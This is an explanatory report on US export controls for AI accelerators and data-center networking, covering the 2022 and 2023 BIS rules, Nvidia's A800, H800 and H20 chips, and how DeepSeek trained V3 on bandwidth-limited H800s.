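# Controls on AI accelerators and on the networks that link data centers

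## AI accelerators, the links between them, and why regulators target both

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Developers of the largest models buy accelerators by the tens of thousands and connect them into clusters so they can work together on one job. Since October 2022, the United States has used export law to keep the most powerful accelerators out of China. Since then, officials and researchers have also written or proposed limits on clusters and on the links within and between data centers.

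The series began in 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. The rule imposed controls on certain advanced chips and on computers containing them, and separately restricted items for supercomputers in China. BIS justified it by citing China's drive to modernize its military, in part with civilian technology. The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and counts computing capacity across data centers that their operators have linked. Nearly all of these measures depend on easily misread figures from a chip's specification sheet.

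### What an accelerator does

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the central operations of AI come down to multiplying matrices and vectors. That work splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time. The basic one is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In 2017 Nvidia, the dominant maker, began adding circuits called Tensor Cores, each of which performed 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle in the first generation. The H100, Nvidia's ninth-generation data center GPU (Nvidia, 2022), has 528 Tensor Cores of a later, faster design.

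The chip runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number, though rounding error increases. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. The table gives the figures for the version of the H100 used in large servers.

| Property | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|
| Dense operations at 16 bits | about 989 trillion per second |
| Dense operations at 8 bits | about 1,979 trillion per second |
| Memory | 80 GB |
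| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Links to other chips in the server | 900 GB/s, both directions added together |
| Network port to other servers | 400 Gb/s in each direction |
| Die area | 814 square millimeters |

Nvidia's datasheet lists numbers twice as high for the first two rows, 1,979 trillion operations at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to a footnote, these figures include the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros in matrices where at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. "Dense" figures leave the shortcut out, and US regulators count dense operations.

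Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch data from memory. It tends to be the bottleneck in inference, while processing speed tends to be the bottleneck in training, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by IFP, a Washington think tank that favors tight controls. Performance density is processing performance divided by die area, the size of the piece of silicon.

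### Three kinds of network

A scale-up network joins accelerators within a server or rack, a scale-out network joins servers and racks within one data center, and a scale-across network joins data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* reports that scale-across networks are only now arriving, because single sites are running short of power, cooling and space.

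The H100's scale-up network is NVLink, Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection. Any two of the eight H100s in a server can exchange data at the full 900 GB/s, according to Nvidia's white paper on the chip. A lower-power H100 for standard servers can link to only one other chip, at 600 GB/s. The scale-out network usually runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a networking standard for supercomputers. H100 servers use 400 Gb/s ports, and newer Ethernet equipment reaches 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s.

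Chip makers quote link speeds in gigabytes per second (GB/s), while network makers use gigabits per second (Gb/s). A byte is eight bits, so the 400 Gb/s port moves 50 GB/s. Chip makers also tend to add the two directions of a link together, while network makers quote one direction. The H100's 900 GB/s comes from 18 links that each carry 25 GB/s each way, so at most 450 GB/s can leave the chip. The connection inside the server is therefore nine times as fast as the network port, though a reader who compared 900 with 400 directly would think it was only about twice as fast.

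A typical speed per chip is harder to state between data centers, because all the chips at a site share the same trunk lines. For example, if 16,000 accelerators share a hundred 800 Gb/s channels, each gets 5 Gb/s, or about 0.6 GB/s. Distance also adds a delay that no equipment can remove. Light travels roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond in glass fiber, so a message takes about 5 milliseconds to reach a site 1,000 kilometers away. Congestion and lost packets add further delay.

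### Why training needs fast links

Clusters have grown because single chips have not kept up with demand. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center GPUs has doubled about every 17 months, and they cite studies in which the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Developers make up the difference largely by using more chips. According to Nvidia's 2022 account of the H100, training the language model Megatron-Turing NLG took eight weeks on 2,048 chips of the generation before the H100. Clusters today can exceed 100,000 chips.

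Those chips have to share one model. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters might have 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. At 16 bits each, the parameters alone fill 140 GB, more than the memory of an H100, and training needs several times that for its working data. A developer with 1,024 H100s might process about 4 million tokens (word fragments) in each training step, as 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The arithmetic for one step would then take at least 1.7 seconds, even if every chip ran at its peak rate. Large training runs combine three common ways of dividing the work.

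Tensor parallelism divides each matrix among a group of chips. Each chip holds a slice of every layer and computes a partial result, and the group must add these results together before the next calculation can start. In the usual scheme, this happens four times per layer for every sequence, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its output to the next group. The chips send data only at the boundaries between blocks. Some chips sit idle at the start, when later groups wait for the first output, and at the end, when earlier groups run out of work. With *p* groups and *m* batches, the idle share is (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1), which is about 16 percent for 4 groups and 16 batches.

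Data parallelism makes full copies of the model and gives each copy different training data. In each step, every copy computes its own gradients (the proposed corrections to the parameters), and the copies must average them before the next step.

Suppose now that the 1,024 chips hold 32 copies of the model, each spread over four servers of eight chips. The chips within each server use tensor parallelism, and the four servers use pipeline parallelism. The table shows what a chip in one of the two middle servers of the pipeline must send in one step. The times assume that the chips exchange data around a ring, a standard method.

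| Method | What a chip sends | How often per step | Total per step | Time at 450 GB/s | Time at 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | partial results within each layer | 1,280 times | about 300 GB | 0.7 s | 6 s |
| Pipeline | results at the edge of its block of layers | 32 times | about 4 GB | 0.01 s | 0.1 s |
| Data | gradients | once | about 8.5 GB | 0.02 s | 0.2 s |

The arithmetic takes 1.7 seconds, so tensor parallelism is workable over the scale-up network but far too slow over the scale-out network. The other two methods can use the slower network, especially since chips can send some of the data while they compute. Across 1,000 kilometers, the 5-millisecond delay alone would add more than 6 seconds to the 1,280 tensor exchanges, but very little to a single exchange of gradients. Developers can also make that exchange less frequent with low-communication training, in which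 groups of chips work separately for many steps at a time.

Averages somewhat understate the problem, because the chips work in lockstep and one that receives its data late holds up the others. Tom's Hardware notes that such delays can dramatically reduce the performance of a whole cluster. A cap on link speed therefore reduces performance even if every chip keeps its full processing power. The size of the reduction depends on which link the cap applies to and how the developer has divided the model.

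### Total processing performance

Since October 2023 US rules have condensed a chip's speed into a single number, its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates on dense matrices, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the datasheet's dense figure. For the H100 at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832. At 16 bits, the rate is half and the bit length double, so the result is the same. At 64 bits, a precision used for scientific simulation, 67 × 64 gives only 4,288. Where the results differ, the highest counts. Someone who overlooks the asterisk and starts from 3,958 will get about 31,700, twice the correct value.

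Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from appearing faster, or crossing a limit, merely because it handles shorter numbers. This correction works less well for some recent chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues list Nvidia's 2025 B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

TPP can also be summed across chips. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million "aggregate TPP" for data centers, which 758 H100s would reach at 15,832 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

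TPP does not account for memory or links. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has the same processor die and the same TPP, but its larger and faster memory makes it clearly better for inference.

### How a US export control works

Suppose a dealer in Germany wants to sell a server with eight H100s to a company in Shanghai. The dealer must first check whether the goods are on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a technical description. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Each entry also lists the reasons for control, which, together with the destination, determine whether the dealer needs a license from BIS.

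The seller does need one for China, which belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the current requirement as covering D:5, two other country groups, and five countries that BIS added in November 2026 because it saw a risk of diversion there: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

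A license requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on the license review policy, which is the standard officials use to judge applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. It also applied the presumption of denial to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the first group, so the Shanghai company could not avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in a third country. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably without changing the technical threshold.

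End-use rules instead depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, and can require a license for a shipment that would otherwise need none. The October 2022 restriction on supercomputers was an end-use rule, as is the central provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which concerns data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the end customer triggers the rule, wherever the data center is. Such rules also depend on what the seller knows, but avoiding questions does not protect a seller, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant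 Computing Power* (2026) points out.

US law binds a German dealer even though the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100. One basis is the foreign direct product rule, which places certain goods made abroad under US jurisdiction if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that relies on such technology. Another is US content in foreign goods. A *de minimis* exception normally exempts small shares of such content, but Jones Day notes that the remote-access restriction of 2026 has no such exception.

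### Why regulate the hardware

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips, and the chips are the easiest to count. Analysts can tell from public information that in June 2025 the "Colossus" cluster of the company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200 chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, base a scheme for international agreements on how easily chips can be counted. An international body would oversee chip production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. They concede that some people would still get hold of small numbers of unregistered chips, but argue that the most powerful models need very many chips and probably carry most of the risk to international security.

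Chips are also excludable, meaning that a chip delivered to one buyer is not available to another, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a finished model can copy it again. Cloud computing weakens this excludability considerably, because a company that cannot import an accelerator may be able to rent one over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the new rule.

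Few firms make the chips, so regulators have few suppliers to monitor. Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs, according to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Whether buyers shut out of that market can find other suppliers is much disputed. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. IFP estimates that China will produce only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the US in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026, because it lacks the capacity to make enough processor dies and high-bandwidth memory. If that is right, US sales would add to China's stock of chips and displace little domestic production. But this depends on the forecast, and a long embargo gives Chinese firms and their government more reason to expand production beyond it.

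The case for controlling links is that buyers could otherwise replace a powerful chip with several weaker ones. IFP itself remarks that per-chip figures have limited strategic relevance where buyers can network chips into clusters of whatever total performance they want. Ten chips with a tenth of the power each match the larger chip on paper, but they can replace it only if they exchange data fast enough. A limit on links therefore makes the limit on chips harder to evade, at least in principle.

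### The objection that thresholds age

Any fixed performance threshold in a rule about computers will eventually cover ordinary machines. If chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, they will be about seven times faster in four years, and a limit that once covered only the best accelerators will begin to cover much less advanced products. Algorithms also improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing, perhaps on hardware that the rule never covered.

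The performance measure used in export controls can become outdated, as can the threshold. US controls once rated computers by "composite theoretical performance". The government replaced that formula because, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it did not adequately distinguish systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors from the specialized vector supercomputers that worried national security officials. Raising the threshold would not have fixed this problem. TPP could also need replacing if memory or networking comes to matter more than arithmetic.

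How serious this objection is depends on what the control is for. A fixed threshold works fairly well for keeping a rival behind, because each new generation of chips widens the gap between what the leader can buy and what the rival can. Better algorithms help both sides, but the side with more chips can run more experiments to find them. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach permanently, the objection seems largely correct, and a hardware limit can only delay access to that ability.

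Governments can also revise their thresholds. Aarne and Petrie accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect and want the parties to an agreement to monitor and renegotiate them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the parameters of ECCN 3A090 a year after introducing them, following consultations with its industry advisory committees and 43 public comments. Commenters complained that the rules were too complex for smaller firms to follow and asked for longer notice of changes. BIS simplified some of the calculations but would not promise long notice, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

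## The 600 GB/s limit of October 2022 and Nvidia's A800 and H800

The first version of ECCN 3A090 covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more and had a processing score of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100, the main data center GPU of the time, met both conditions, as did the new H100. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on each chip and leaving the processing speed that matters for AI unchanged. The resulting chips, the A800 and H800, were legal to sell to China for about a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which makes V3 the best public evidence of how much the slower links mattered.

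### The two conditions

The entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule counts a chip's "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs". This total adds the two directions of each link together, as chip makers do, and includes every kind of connection, such as PCIe, the standard link to a server's main processor and network cards. It excludes bandwidth to volatile memory. The entry applies to chips that have or "are programmable to have" the controlled rate, so a cap set in software would not exempt a chip. One commenter asked the bureau to explain exactly how to calculate the rate.

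The processing score multiplies speed by bit length, much as TPP has done since 2023. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. The entry has separate calculations for ordinary processors, for simpler units such as artificial neurons, and for analog circuits, and it adds the scores together if a chip mixes them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the limits apply to a circuit board as a whole, so a manufacturer could not avoid them by putting several weaker chips on one board.

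The thresholds were right at the level of the A100. It performs 312 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s.

| Chip | NVLink speed, both directions | Processing score | Covered in October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 GB/s | 2,000 | no |
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | no |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 15,832 | yes |
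| H800 | 400 GB/s | 15,832 | no |

PCIe adds at most 128 GB/s to these link speeds, which changes none of the results.

*DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025) is testimony to a House of Representatives committee that draws on interviews with government and industry sources. According to the testimony, officials knew that the rule would block the A100 and H100, and they inferred that Chinese customers would have to use the V100 instead. But by 2023 those customers could buy chips with almost eight times the V100's processing score.

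### Link speed as a sign of data center use

The rule's preamble describes BIS's worries about AI and supercomputers but does not explain why the entry tests link speed. The usual explanation comes from outside analysts. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published soon after the rule, interprets the test as a way to limit the controls to chips meant for networking in data centers. Chips that work alone in a single machine, such as those in game consoles, would stay on sale.

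With a processing threshold alone, BIS would have needed some other way to exempt gaming graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, one such card, also scores above 4,800, and CSET's classification of it under the 2023 rules depends on that score. The link condition excluded the 4090 because the card has no NVLink and communicates only over PCIe, at 64 GB/s.

The rule had two weaknesses. Its 600 GB/s threshold was too high, because a chip with a transfer rate between 64 GB/s and 600 GB/s can be fully suited to data centers and still escape control. The rule also covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a manufacturer needed to avoid just one and would naturally choose the one that affected its customers least.

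BIS used a lower figure elsewhere in the same rule. ECCN 3A991.p covers chips with links of 150 GB/s or more, or with quite modest processing speed, but it requires a license mainly for destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. If 3A090 had used 150 GB/s instead of 600, it would still have excluded the RTX 4090 but would have covered both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia could have cut the links further to comply, but the resulting chips would have been much worse for training.

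### Nvidia's modified chips

Officials had considered that Nvidia might design a chip for China that exceeded one threshold and stayed below the other. According to Allen, they assumed this would take several years, as a new AI chip normally does. They overlooked that Nvidia could modify finished chips instead. Nvidia builds spare parts into its designs so that it can still sell chips with small manufacturing defects, and it can permanently switch off parts of a chip by blowing tiny fuses. It blew fuses on A100s to bring the links below the limit, and called the result the A800. Because this change is permanent, the phrase "programmable to have" did not cover the A800.

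Nvidia began selling the A800 in November 2022, a month after BIS announced the rule, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication. The H800 followed in 2023, and Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it.

Press reports disagree about the speed of the H800's links, partly because Nvidia declined to give details. Reuters cited a source in the Chinese chip industry who said that Nvidia had cut the H100's rate by about half. Tom's Hardware and Data Center Dynamics both converted this to 300 GB/s. But the H100's rate is 900 GB/s, so half would be 450 GB/s. The two outlets may have halved the A100's rate of 600 GB/s instead.

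*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the hardware behind the model, states that the H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 GB/s, down from 900. It also reports that about 160 GB/s is achievable in practice in one direction, out of a nominal 200. The press figure of 300 GB/s is incompatible with that measurement, because a 300 GB/s link could carry at most 150 GB/s each way. The paper adds that the H800 has reduced 64-bit performance, which hardly matters for AI training.

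### How much slower links slow down training

An H100 can send 9 GB to the other chips in its server in 20 milliseconds, at 450 GB/s in one direction. The same transfer takes 45 milliseconds on an H800, which is limited to 200 GB/s. At these nominal speeds, every transfer over NVLink takes 2.25 times as long on the H800.

Training does not take 2.25 times as long, because chips spend much of their time on arithmetic, which is equally fast on both. The earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips shows the difference. Each training step took at least 1.7 seconds of arithmetic, and tensor parallelism required each chip to send about 300 GB over NVLink. If the chips stop computing whenever they exchange data, the two times add up:

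step time = arithmetic time + data sent ÷ link speed

But developers can often arrange for chips to compute and communicate at once. A chip might send its results for one batch of text while it works on the next. With perfect overlap, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two activities:

step time = the larger of (arithmetic time) and (data sent ÷ link speed)

| | H100 | H800 | Increase |
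|---|---|---|---|
| Sending 300 GB over NVLink | 0.67 s | 1.50 s | 125% |
| Whole step, no overlap | 2.37 s | 3.20 s | 35% |
| Whole step, half the transfer time hidden | 2.03 s | 2.45 s | 20% |
| Whole step, all the transfer time hidden | 1.70 s | 1.70 s | 0% |

Perfect overlap is hard to achieve with tensor parallelism because each calculation has to wait for the sum of the previous results. A developer can split a batch in two and compute one half while the chips exchange data for the other, but this takes careful programming and adds overhead. The example overstates the speed of the arithmetic, though, because real chips run well below their peak rates. If the arithmetic took twice as long, the increase without any overlap would be about 20 percent instead of 35.

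The H800 also connected to other servers as fast as the H100 did. Zhao and colleagues describe servers with eight H800s and eight InfiniBand ports of 400 Gb/s, the same port speed as in H100 servers. Pipeline and data parallelism, which mostly use those ports, were therefore no slower. Nvidia had slowed the scale-up network but not the scale-out network, which joins separate servers into a large cluster.

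### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese trading firm that had long run its own data centers. Allen thinks this background shows in DeepSeek's methods, since trading firms of this kind work hard to make their hardware run faster. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token.

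This design reduces computation but requires a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek's technical report estimates that, without countermeasures, this communication would take about as long as the computation. DeepSeek used several methods to reduce the communication or run it at the same time as the computation.

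DeepSeek trained without any tensor parallelism because, Zhao and colleagues explain, it is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. This is the clearest case of DeepSeek adapting its training to Nvidia's bandwidth cut.

To reduce traffic between servers, DeepSeek's router limits each token to four servers, although its eight experts could otherwise sit in eight. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each server and then moves over NVLink to the right chips inside it. In practice NVLink was still about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, at 160 GB/s against 50. It could therefore pass a token to about three experts in a server in the time InfiniBand took to deliver the token there, which is more than the average of two experts per server when eight are spread over four servers.

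InfiniBand was thus the tighter bottleneck, even after Nvidia slowed NVLink. A company with H100s and the same network ports would have had much the same reason to limit traffic between servers. The October 2022 limit explains only part of this routing method, which commentators often cite as a response to export controls.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units, called streaming multiprocessors, to move data between InfiniBand and NVLink and to combine results from different experts. These units, about 15 percent of the total, cannot work on the model's matrices while they do this. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a waste and ask hardware makers for dedicated circuits to do the job. But an H100 running the same model would also need some units for communication, so the H800's slower links do not account for all of the 15 percent.

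DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that the chips compute for one while they exchange data for the other. DeepSeek claims in its technical report that this hides nearly all of the traffic between experts. DualPipe uses more memory, because each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved that part of the traffic.

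Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours by DeepSeek's account, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text the model can handle and doing the final tuning brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

The H800s could have done this work in the reported time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Spread over the reported chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 35 percent of the H800's dense peak at 16 bits. We can't tell from this calculation how much faster H100s would have been, especially since V3 did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high. A matching run on H100s would be the most direct way to measure the difference, but DeepSeek published none.

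### The dispute over cost and chips

V3 became famous for its reported training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental rate of $2 per hour. Many people compared this with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies were spending. Allen rejects the comparison because the figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments that preceded the final run. He also cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers. According to SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous sources, their stock included 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market.

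A successful final run on 2,048 H800s would show that 400 GB/s is enough to train a model of this kind, even if DeepSeek spent billions on its whole research program. That evidence would be weaker if DeepSeek did not really use H800s for the run.

DeepSeek had a reason to conceal any H100s it had, since no one could legally sell them to China. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024, before DeepSeek released V3. Some Chinese media also claimed that DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on H100s.

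The design of V3 suggests otherwise. Allen cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with limited links. Allen concludes that a model as good as V3 can be trained entirely on H800s, though this does not prove that DeepSeek owned nothing else. That conclusion seems right, mainly because DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism. DeepSeek's limit on traffic between servers is weaker evidence, since it would also have helped a company with H100s.

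### Did the limit fail?

Many analysts think it did. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) say in *Wafer Wars*, a SemiAnalysis article, that companies could lower the bandwidth slightly and keep nearly identical performance in real AI applications. They report that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. Precise sales figures for these chips are not public, but Allen notes that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China, which include other products, exceeded $9 billion in the year to 31 October 2023. Still, that total is surprising given Nvidia's warning in September 2022 that the restrictions might cost it up to $400 million a quarter.

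Former officials told Allen that by December 2022 it was also clear inside the administration that the policy would not have the intended effect. BIS did not change the rule until October 2023, when it explained that chips outside the original controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally stockpile these chips, and a later rule could do little about those that had already arrived.

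The limit also arguably hindered Chinese developers, though only slightly. Tom's Hardware expected Chinese companies to need more H800s than H100s for the same work, and the example above suggests between zero and about a third more, depending on how much communication the developer can hide. DeepSeek seems to have lost little performance, but it gave up a standard method of dividing models and put a lot of specialized engineering into communication. Less skilled teams would probably have lost more. Every later project that uses the same chips also faces this burden, although companies can copy methods that others have published.

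These two views are compatible. The limit was meant to hold Chinese buyers to roughly the level of the V100, and it clearly failed to do so. It made the chips somewhat worse, but a penalty of 20 or even 35 percent is small compared with the difference between a V100 and an H800, and a buyer could make up for it by ordering more chips.

A fixed limit on link speed might have become a greater constraint as chips got faster. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 8 bits. If its 16-bit speed rose by the same factor, the arithmetic in the example would take about 0.75 seconds per step, while sending 300 GB over a 400 GB/s link would still take 1.5 seconds. Even if the arithmetic fully overlapped with the sending, the chips would be idle half the time unless developers found ways to send less data, as DeepSeek did. BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, before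 chips of that speed existed.

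## The October 2023 processing limits and Nvidia's H20

On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a new version of ECCN 3A090 that covers chips based on their processing performance, regardless of the speed of their links. The change ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Nvidia's replacement for that market, the H20, has 15 percent of the H100's processing performance but equally fast links and faster memory. Chinese companies could generally buy it without a US license until April 2025, when the government imposed a license requirement based on its link and memory speeds.

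### Why BIS dropped the link test

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that it removed "interconnect bandwidth" because of public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting the H800 immediately, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP).

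In the published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded to a question about how to calculate the transfer rate by saying that it was retaining the parameter in 3A090. The new 3A090 entry contains no transfer rate, so the response looks like a drafting error. The 150 GB/s condition in 3A991.p remains.

### The new thresholds

The revised entry uses TPP and performance density (TPP divided by die area). A data center chip falls under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table.

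| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | license, presumption of denial |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | license, presumption of denial |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | notification |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | notification |

The notification procedure is a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the sale in advance, and BIS has 25 days to review it with other agencies and can refuse it. One notification covers repeated shipments under the same purchase order. The exception does not apply to military buyers or uses.

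Chips not designed or marketed for data centers face lighter controls. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are outside 3A090, whatever their density, and those at 4,800 or above qualify for the notification procedure. This keeps ordinary gaming cards on sale, as the link test had done. CSET expects officials to judge a chip's purpose from the maker's publicity and from features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, so links still matter a little as evidence.

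The 2022 chip controls applied only to China and Macau. The new rule also extended them to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS was worried that dealers there would divert chips to China. It had also seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centers abroad.

### Density as an answer to small chips

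A buyer can train a large model on weaker chips by using more of them, so BIS wanted to cover some chips with a TPP well below 4,800. CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 but could not do so with TPP alone, because the rule would also have covered gaming cards and discontinued data center chips. Performance density separates new data center chips from old ones because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more processing into each square millimeter.

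If a designer divided an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy three times as many to match the A100. But each would also have a third of the die area, so the density would stay at 6.0 and each chip would need a license. Export Compliance Daily reported that one official described the measure as a guard against "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string smaller chips together to get similar performance.

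The limit of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 square millimeters. The A100 and H100 dies are about that size, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. BIS seems to have taken its old limit for a full-size die and scaled it down for smaller ones.

This protection does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If a designer divided an H100 into ten chips, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and would escape 3A090 at any density. BIS no longer limits the links between such chips, either. The chips would have to sit on separate circuit boards, because BIS adds up the performance of all the chips on a board. The main obstacle to such a design is expense, because the customer would have to pay for ten times as many packages and a much larger network.

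### Which area counts

The "applicable die area" is the area of all logic dies that use non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that manufacturers generally use in processes of 16 nanometers and below. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's density by attaching a large, cheap die from an older process. CSET reports that a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that caches, the small, fast memories on the logic die, count toward the area, but separate stacks of memory do not.

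Switched-off circuits also count toward the die area, because the definition includes the whole die. Designers therefore have a reason to use more silicon than a chip needs. They can lower its performance density by disabling part of a large die or by adding extra cache, which could also make the chip more useful for inference.

The table applies the thresholds to five Nvidia chips, using published die sizes.

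| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | not covered |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | license |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | license |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | notification |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | not covered |

The A100 narrowly exceeds both limits in paragraph a, and the H800 exceeds them by more than a factor of three. The RTX 4090 would need a full license if Nvidia sold it for data centers. As a gaming card it needs only a notification, and a version about 10 percent slower would need neither.

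The H20 performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which puts its TPP about 1 percent under the limit of 2,400 in b.1. At 300 trillion it would have reached that limit, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of sales to China. Its density was 9 percent under the limit of 3.2 in b.2. Nvidia could have doubled the H20's speed and still stayed out of paragraph a, because a TPP of 4,799 on the same die gives a density just below 5.92. It evidently chose a slower chip so that BIS would have no opportunity to block the sales.

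The H20 also shows how the density measure favors large dies. It has the same die size as the H100 but less than a sixth of the processing performance. With the same TPP, a chip with a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have required a notification, and one with a die of 400 square millimeters would have required a license. BIS would therefore have treated an equally powerful chip more strictly for using its silicon more efficiently.

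### What the H20 kept

The 2023 rule came close to holding Chinese customers to the V100's processing performance, as officials had intended in 2022, since the H20's TPP is only 18 percent higher. But the H20's links run at 900 GB/s, three times as fast as the V100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. The H20 also has more memory than the H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) and higher memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35).

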